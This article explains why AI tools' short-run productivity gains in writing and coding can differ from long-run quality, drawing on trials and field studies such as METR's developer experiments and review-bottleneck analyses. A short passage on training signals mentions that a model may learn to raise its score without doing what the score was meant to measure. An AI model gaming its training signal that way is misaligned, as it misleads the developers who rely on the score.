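# Short-run productivity and long-run quality in AI-assisted work

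## What counts as a short-run and a long-run result of AI-assisted work?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot use large language models to draft text, write code and analyse data on request. Most studies of them measure *short-run outcomes*, which appear while a person works or as soon as the work ends, such as the time spent, the amount produced or a grade for the finished piece. *Long-run outcomes* appear days to years later. Examples include the hours a team spends maintaining a program, an error that a client finds in a report, and what a worker can still do when the tool is unavailable.

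Short-run and long-run results can differ. A developer may finish sooner with AI but leave code that colleagues struggle to change. The later effects can also be good. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), an article on the health of software projects, lists automated clean-up of old code and automated test writing among the ways generative AI reduces future maintenance. Results may depend on the task and the tool, and because the tools changed greatly between 2022 and late 2026, a result is hard to interpret without the name of the tool and the year.

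### Three kinds of long-run outcome

One kind of long-run result is the quality of the work product over time, such as whether an analysis still holds when someone reuses it or whether a program stays easy to change. Software engineers use the term *technical debt* for the extra future work that comes from a quick solution to an immediate need. For example, a programmer who types a tax rate into forty files instead of one finishes the job, but has to update all forty when the rate changes. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) quotes Ward Cunningham, the programmer who introduced the metaphor, on when such debt helps: "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly".

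Technical debt, like a bank loan, has a principal and interest. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) defines the principal as what a better solution would cost now, and the interest as the extra cost the project bears in the meantime through slower work, new defects and lost quality. Interest depends on how often the problem comes up, and it stops if nobody touches the code again. Wiese's examples include a manual workaround that takes a developer 15 minutes every day and missing documentation that takes someone a day once a year. Over 220 working days, the workaround takes 55 hours and the missing documentation about eight.

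Researchers can rarely observe maintenance hours across thousands of projects, so many of them count *static-analysis warnings*, the possible flaws that a program flags by reading code without running it. For example, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, describe a case where the checker ESLint flagged a setting that Claude had entered twice in the same block of code. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, prefer the word "warnings" because checkers raise false alarms, and they treat the count as an estimate of the effort needed to review potential issues. As Avgeriou and colleagues point out, a flagged line that never causes extra work is not technical debt. The count also misses some debt, because outdated technology choices and tidy code that nobody on the team understands usually trigger no warnings. A rise in warnings is therefore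 weaker evidence of debt than a rise in maintenance hours.

AI use can also shift work to other people. A report that took its author ten minutes may take a colleague an hour to check. In software, *pull requests* leave a record of this shift. A pull request is a proposed code change that others review before merging it into the project. For example, a volunteer who fixes a date error in an open-source calendar submits the fix as a pull request, and a maintainer reads it, may ask for changes, and accepts or rejects it. According to *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting site GitHub, this process lets teams catch problems before they reach the main version.

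*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) uses that trail to study Microsoft-owned open-source projects before and after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers counted reviews as maintenance effort, and changes that contributors added to their pull requests after first submitting them as rework. They estimate that the most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more after the preview, while their own code submissions fell by 19%. Less active contributors' output rose, so an evaluation limited to them would have found only a gain.

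The remaining kind of long-run outcome is the worker's own ability. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with the AI tool available, and *unassisted performance* is how well the same person does it without the tool. An analyst who writes correct database queries with ChatGPT open but cannot write them when the network is down has high assisted and low unassisted performance. Either measure is a poor guide to the other. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a game-based experiment, found a negative correlation between the two among 97 participants (−0.31). That correlation alone does not show that the assistant lowered anyone's skill, since weaker players may have relied on it more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, the scores of people who used AI overstated their later solo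 performance by 0.22 correct answers a minute. The scores of people who never asked for AI understated their later performance by 0.15, as they kept improving with practice.

The results may depend a lot on what the person asks the AI for. *Delegation use* means asking the AI to produce the answer, text or code, as when a student pastes in a sum and types "answer?". *Explanation use* means asking for hints, concepts or explanations while doing the work oneself, as when the student asks why two fractions need a common denominator. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5 for a set of fraction problems. In one experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly got answers directly, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications.

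*Deskilling* is the loss, through lack of practice, of an ability that a worker already had, as when a pilot's navigation fades after years of automated flight. Studies do not always distinguish it from failing to acquire an ability. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested developers on a programming library that was new to all of them, so a low score could mean that someone had learned less, but not that they had lost an ability.

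The long-run result also depends on the comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which people later check claims unaided and score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised without it, and 60% if they did not practise. Practising with AI has no lasting benefit over ordinary practice in this example, but a ten-point benefit over no practice. To show deskilling, a researcher would need comparable measurements of the same people before and after they used AI.

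### A break-even example

Suppose AI cuts a coding task from 120 minutes to 90. Changing that code over the next few months would have taken the team 10 hours if the developer had written it unaided, but it takes 5% (30 minutes) longer. This cancels the 30 minutes saved on the original task.

| What happens to the code (invented numbers) | Extra later time | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Later work takes 2% longer | 12 minutes | 18 minutes saved |
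| Later work takes 5% longer | 30 minutes | Break-even |
| Later work takes 10% longer | 60 minutes | 30 minutes lost |
| The team discards the code after a week, unchanged | None | 30 minutes saved |

A study that stopped the clock when the developer finished would report the same 25% saving in all four cases.

The break-even slowdown is the time saved divided by the time spent on later work: 30 minutes / 600 minutes, or 5%. If the code needs 40 hours of later work, the break-even slowdown is only 1.25%. If it needs one hour, that work could take 50% longer before the saving disappeared. Because a payroll system usually needs more later work than a one-off chart, the same assistant could be a good choice for the chart but a bad one for the payroll system.

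This arithmetic is incomplete. In the 10% case, the developer still gains half an hour, while whoever maintains the code loses an hour. The value of an hour also varies from day to day. Avgeriou and colleagues note that teams sometimes take on technical debt to meet a contractual release date, and meeting that date may be worth more to them than the interest on the debt. The table also omits what the developer did or did not learn.

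### What the two main study designs can show

A *randomized trial* assigns AI access by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and researchers can attribute a difference in average outcomes to the access. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o, gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and then gave everyone a quiz to complete without AI. The trial provided a short-run outcome, the time taken, and an initial measure of unassisted performance.

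Randomization determines only who gets access to the tool, though. People choose how to use it, so a comparison within the AI group between those who delegate and those who ask for explanations is not randomized. Those who ask for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with. Anthropic, the AI company that published a summary of the same trial, does not claim that style of use caused differences in quiz scores, and each of its style groups had between two and seven people.

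Excluding more people from one group than the other can similarly bias the comparison. In their first fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying answers. The rule removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, which probably left a stronger control group and widened the gap in the final test. The second experiment fixed this by screening everyone on problems they solved before the AI was available.

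Time is the harder limit. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task. Trattner proposes a retest after 7 to 14 days but warns that even this does not establish effects over months, and more participants drop out as the wait gets longer. Late effects may also be small relative to the ordinary variation between people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the standard deviation of completion times is half the mean. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% time saving on the task, and about 1,570 per group for the same chance of detecting a 5% slowdown in later work. Short-run outcomes dominate the literature, perhaps partly because they are so much easier to measure.

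To measure effects over months, researchers often use records of what people did outside an experiment. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters over the same period. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most popular way to look for causes without random assignment in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*. Suppose static-analysis warnings per project rise from 200 to 260 in projects that adopt an AI tool and from 100 to 130 in projects that do not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 60 minus 30, or 30 extra warnings per project.

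That estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, adopters would have changed as the others did. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses that this assumption takes the place of random assignment and depends on the scale of measurement. In the invented example, the estimated effect is 30 extra warnings when changes are measured in counts, but zero when they are measured in percentages, because both groups rose by 30%. He and colleagues use logarithms, which amounts to comparing percentage changes.

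As He and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what adopters would have done without the tool. Researchers usually check whether adopters and the comparison group moved together before adoption. This check helps, but *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) notes that parallel movement beforehand is neither necessary nor sufficient for the parallel-trends assumption to hold. For example, if adopters took up the tool just as they began a hectic rewrite, data from before adoption would not show the rewrite's effect.

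Such studies also have to infer who used AI. He and colleagues date the adoption of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, from a configuration file in each of 806 projects. The file shows that someone set Cursor up, but not how much anyone used it. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to practice that already included some AI. Xu and colleagues could not see individual use. They compared projects in the five programming languages that the Copilot preview officially supported, including Python, with projects in languages such as Java and C, in the year before and the year after the launch. Anything else that affected Python but not Java in that period would look like an effect of Copilot. But unlike a 35-minute trial, both studies follow real projects for months.

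### Training signals

The timing of measurement also affects how AI models are trained. A *training signal* is the score or feedback that a model is adjusted to increase. If raters prefer shorter answers, for example, training makes short answers more likely. An outcome that appears after scoring can't influence that round of training. In a case from *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant that it never defined, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. A rater who approved the code at a glance on the first day would have rewarded the mistake, but a test that ran the script could have caught it. Developers can still include later outcomes in training if they wait for them or find an early measurement that predicts them, though a model may learn to raise the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Liu,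 Christian and colleagues describe current assistants as optimized only for short-term helpfulness. Their experiments tested users, not training methods, so that description is a premise that needs separate evidence.

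## How much does AI assistance speed up or improve the task at hand?

In randomized trials of AI tools from 2022 and 2023, people with AI usually finished sooner, and graders usually rated their work higher. Later evidence is less clear. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The same research group ran a second trial that year but called its own data unreliable because so many programmers were unwilling to work without AI.

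### The first experiments

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early 2023 experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals were each given two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half were offered ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for the second task. The control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time, and its grades were 18% higher. The graders worked in the same occupations as the participants and did not know who had used AI.

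Most of the gain came from text that ChatGPT wrote by itself. A third of the AI group submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less doing so. Their grades were no better than those of raw ChatGPT output. The tasks did not require precise facts, partly because thorough fact-checking would have been too expensive. Noy and Zhang expected that in real jobs, checking ChatGPT's output would use up some of the time saved.

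An early programming experiment found an even larger time saving. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. The paper calls the reduction "55.8% faster", but finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working about 2.3 times as fast.

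To finish, participants had to get the server to pass twelve tests that they could see from the start. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so participants had little reason to write code that a colleague could maintain. The researchers, most of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, did not examine code quality.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials from 2022 and 2023 in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their colleagues, for use in their ordinary work. Developers who took up the tool completed 26% more pull requests a week. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The separate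 estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved about 10% more of the pull requests they saw, but at Accenture the success rate of builds (attempts to compile the program) fell by 17%.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. In this group, those with GPT-4 (the April 2023 version) completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and earned average grades of about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for those without AI.

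The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case to be hard for GPT-4. The spreadsheet the consultants were given seemed complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Time taken | Coherence grade (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
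| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The coherence graders did not know the right answer, and even when they compared only wrong recommendations, they preferred the AI users' work. A firm that tracked only time and grades would have counted this a success, and a client could have found the error months later. The trial can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Newer models may well solve that task.

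In all four papers, less skilled or less experienced people tended to gain the most, and the same pattern appears among customer-support agents. In the shoe tasks, for example, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier unaided task improved more than the others. These findings left open how much AI helps experts with work they know well.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

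Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished code as a pull request, made the changes reviewers requested, and reported their total working time. That time therefore includes some later work that the web-server experiment left out, but nothing after the merge.

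The researchers estimated the percentage change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for that. With only 16 developers, the data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to a severe one.

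The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts outside the trial were further off: economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could estimate in general but misjudged the difference AI made. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain the error, but the evidence for this is unclear.

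Self-reports can also underestimate the gain. In the web-server experiment, the freelancers who had used Copilot estimated a gain of 35% on average, well below the measured one. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average. Because self-reports can err in either direction, researchers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount to the rest, which suggests that inexperience with the tool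 doesn't explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative because the subgroups are small.

These results seem to conflict with the gains at Microsoft and elsewhere, but the studies differed in their people, projects, tools and outcome measures. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces. They argue that a company's conventions keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Becker and colleagues avoided the problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether developers could use AI on it. In their trial, developers with AI took longer to finish but wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so measuring lines of code would have suggested a large productivity gain.

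Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from their trial. They thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even the developers in their trial.

### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from more than 800 tasks. The last column of this table applies each estimate to a task that takes an hour without AI.

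| Trial and developers | Change in task time | Interval | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes (61 to 83) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes (37 to 65) |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes (51 to 65) |

The returning developers went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speedup. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", which makes sense only if −18% is read as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that overstated the result as an established 18% productivity boost. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither would be firm evidence of a speedup even without other problems.

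The main problem was that the developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

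A randomized trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks they are unwilling to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 200 of 1,000 minutes, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the saving in the trial falls to 50 of 700 minutes, or about 7%. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the tasks the developer was willing to do with or without AI.

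Some people also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. One developer completed none of theirs. If people drop the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make unaided work look faster than it is.

The time spent on a task also became hard to measure, because a developer might start an AI agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and some developers ran several agents at once. The agent looks slow if all the waiting time is counted but fast if only the minutes spent on prompts and checks are, even though keeping track of several jobs may slow down all of them. Some developers also said the quality of their work was different with AI, for example because it had more or fewer tests, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

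METR judged that the missing developers and tasks probably made its estimates of AI's speedup too low, and that AI was likely speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, because developers were turning down paid work on tasks of their own choosing to avoid working without AI. But the 2025 trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, so their reluctance is weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

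### Speed, value and comparisons between models

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, published in May, reports a median estimate of 3x for how much faster AI made their work. The median estimate for how much more value they produced was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question.

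The gap between speed and value can arise when AI changes which tasks people choose. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but that the project did not need much. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, therefore separates three measures and finds that they can differ substantially.

Suppose AI cuts an analyst's ten-hour analysis to eight hours. The analyst spends the two saved hours on dashboards that would have taken 20 hours without AI. The dashboards are worth as much to the team as four hours of the analyst's earlier, unaided work.

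| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 10 hours of work in 8 | 1.25x |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 30 hours of work in 10 | 3x |
| Value produced | worth 14 hours of old work, not 10 | 1.4x |

All three figures are correct, but the 3x figure would badly mislead a manager who wanted to know how much more useful work the team could deliver.

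The survey answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

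Counts of output don't need a control group either, but they rely on strong assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from a report that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic models, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, and the extra lines in METR's 2025 trial are a reason to doubt that it is as concise.

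Access to a company's internal evidence could help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses such evidence. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so outside readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

In November 2026, METR returned to randomization in a pilot where every participant had AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

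This design avoids two of the earlier problems, because nobody has to work without AI and everyone gets the same task, so nobody can withhold one. But the 1.8x is only the advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 on a single task. Fable 5's total gain over unaided work would be much larger than 1.8x if Opus 4.6 itself saved a lot of time, and smaller if Opus 4.6 slowed people down. The pilot has no unaided group, so it can't measure that total gain.

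### What the loss of a control group means for long-run studies

Control groups were already hard to keep in 2023. Cui and colleagues report that Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group asked for access. By late 2025, many developers would not give up AI even for half of their tasks. METR expects randomized trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

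METR proposes, among other remedies, running shorter, more intense experiments, possibly at higher pay. This may work for short-run outcomes, because paying people to go without AI for a day is feasible, but a day is too short to measure an effect that takes months to appear.

How long a control group must work without AI depends on the long-run outcome being studied. To study maintenance, researchers need some code written without AI, but the developers can return to their usual tools once they have written it. Researchers can then follow code written with and without AI for a year while everyone uses AI. Skill is much harder to study because the control group must avoid AI for as long as the effect takes to develop. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, which was too low for many developers, six months of full-time work would cost about $50,000 per person. A control group of 63, enough to detect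 the 25% time saving in the earlier sample-size example, would cost about $3 million.

The people who accept such an offer may also be unusual. They may gain little from AI, or care a lot about keeping their unaided skills, so a result for them might not apply to someone who delegates most of a job to agents.

Having each person work both with and without AI, as METR did, causes a different problem over long periods, because the measured saving can grow if people become slower at working alone. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone and 50 with AI, a saving of 17%. If, after a year of heavy AI use, the task takes the developer 70 minutes alone and still 50 with AI, the measured saving rises to 29%, although the developer is no faster with the tool. METR has not shown that this happened to its returning developers, and better tools are a more obvious reason for their improved estimate.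 A long-run study would have to track unassisted performance separately to tell these two causes apart.

Comparing two AI models, as in the November pilot, avoids the recruitment problem but can miss a harm that the models share. If both reduced their users' unassisted performance by 10%, the difference between the groups would be zero. Such a trial could still show which model leaves code that is easier to maintain. Researchers could also give everyone the same model and randomly assign people either to delegate work to it or to ask it for explanations. This would test whether how people use AI affects their skill, without asking anyone to give it up.

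People willing to work without AI were much easier to find in 2022 and 2023, and researchers can still track what happened to them and their work. But the coding tool their colleagues had then mostly autocompleted code, so researchers may learn little from the results about agents that write whole programs.

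## Does faster individual work lead to more finished work?

Finished work has also increased, but by much less, according to two large 2026 studies of software development. Both examined *coding agents*, AI tools that can write and edit code across several files from an instruction. Developers with agents produced far more code, but the gain shrank between writing code and delivering a product.

### From code to completed tasks

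*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams, and cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. The data also show when each firm adopted AI tools.

The firms adopted agents at different times, so the researchers used a staggered form of difference-in-differences. If one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm does so in October, the researchers can use the second firm's spring and summer results to estimate how the first would have done without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which may have little to do with a firm's growth. The comparison would be misleading if firms hurried through those steps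 because they were about to expand.

The table shows their August 2026 estimates for agents and for the earlier assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat. A *commit* is a set of changes that a developer saves together. An *issue* is a task in the tracking program Jira, such as repairing a login page, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
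|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Resolved issues | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

For agents, the data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. A smaller rise is possible, but even 12% would be only about half the increase in pull requests. The number of completed "epics", Jira's term for whole features or projects, also didn't change significantly.

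The firms could have used the time saved to employ fewer engineers, which would be a productivity gain even if output stayed flat. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%, so some of the productivity gain may have come from employing fewer engineers.

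Code review became the bottleneck, according to the August paper. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, reports that average review time rose 49% and comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. According to a blog post about the update, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The last figure is borderline statistically significant, but it exceeds the August ceiling of 12%, so that ceiling no longer holds. Finished work probably increased at these firms, though by well under half as much as pull requests.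 Review slowed further, with the time from submission to approval up 56.1%.

### From code to released software

The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 individual developers instead of firms. It combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot, and covered three generations of tools: autocomplete in 2022, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone and submit a pull request. The data on agents come from developers who adopted them in 2025.

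The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a non-adopter in the same year might have been using AI privately. The effects below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The totals are sums of the three effects.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
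| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No separate estimate | +30% |

A *release* is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. The totals are only a rough guide to what one developer gained, because they add up estimates from different groups of people in different years. They are also averages of each person's percentage change, so occasional contributors count as much as full-time programmers. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62% among the most active.

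People may also adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. Even if that whole rise came from people adopting Docker at busy times, a similar bias would explain only a small part of the agents' effect on commits.

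The release figures are less certain than the commit figures. The method needs a baseline, so it leaves out developers who released nothing in the weeks before adoption, including those whose first release came afterward. Only about 16% of Claude Code's adopters remained. The effect on releases also varied by tool, at 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex.

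More new apps reached the public. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, compared with about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play recovered less, after years of decline.

However, total use of new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. After agents arrived, these totals stayed flat for iPhone and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

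The new apps may be worse, or users may have trouble finding them among so many others; the data don't show which. Ratings and downloads are also imperfect measures of value, since an app built for a single club may be very useful to its members but get few ratings. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which Chen and Stratton's data are better suited to measuring.

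### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A large gain on one step produces a small gain overall if the other steps take most of the time. For example, a ten-hour feature might require three hours of coding, two of review, and five of planning, testing and everything else.

| What changes (invented numbers) | Coding | Review | Other work | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 h | 2 h | 5 h | 10 h | None |
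| Coding is twice as fast | 1.5 h | 2 h | 5 h | 8.5 h | 15% |
| Review also takes 50% longer | 1.5 h | 3 h | 5 h | 9.5 h | 5% |
| Review takes 75% longer instead | 1.5 h | 3.5 h | 5 h | 10 h | None |
| Coding is instant, review unchanged | 0 h | 2 h | 5 h | 7 h | 30% |

This calculation treats everyone's hours as interchangeable, but often only a few people can approve a change. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said one senior engineer approved all changes on their project and reviewed the junior's work about once a week. Suppose such a reviewer has 20 hours a week for reviews and receives 20 pull requests that take an hour each. If AI raises the number to 25, five are left over every week. If each also takes 75 minutes to review, the reviewer finishes only 16, so the team completes less than it did before AI.

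Demirer and colleagues describe the same problem with a chain of stages, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. At each stage, people combine what the previous stage produced with their own effort, which the model holds fixed. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A, output at the next stage grows by this factor:

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

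The 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output. The −3 reflects how poorly extra code replaces human effort, and it corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Any elasticity below 1 means that more of one input can't make up for a lack of the other.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula once predicts 54% more files changed, close to the measured 51%. Applying it five times predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. In this model, a tool that wrote unlimited code but did nothing else would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for a reviewer.

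The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the formula's two numbers to match these same autocomplete results. They call the model highly stylized, and it shows only that a human bottleneck could produce the pattern.

Research could have a similar bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number its scientists propose from ten to twenty. The laboratory still tests ten, and its backlog grows by ten a month. But a backlog can also grow while the laboratory finishes more research. If AI also raised testing to fifteen a month, the laboratory would test 50% more hypotheses, and its backlog would still grow by five a month.

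### Other explanations

Worse code could be slowing review. If agents sent reviewers more code of the usual quality, the queue would grow, but reviewers would have no reason to send back a larger share. The share they sent back nearly doubled, while the average size of a pull request did not change significantly, which suggests that drafts needed more repair.

Stricter rules could also explain part of the increase. The junior engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-written commits caused outages. In the November data, bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers may be catching most of the extra flaws. As Woodruff notes, bug report counts are a poor measure of outages, and they don't capture the work of maintaining the code.

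Firms might also just be short of reviewers for now. They have tried to adjust. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. The most active contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects had shifted in the same direction after the 2021 Copilot preview.

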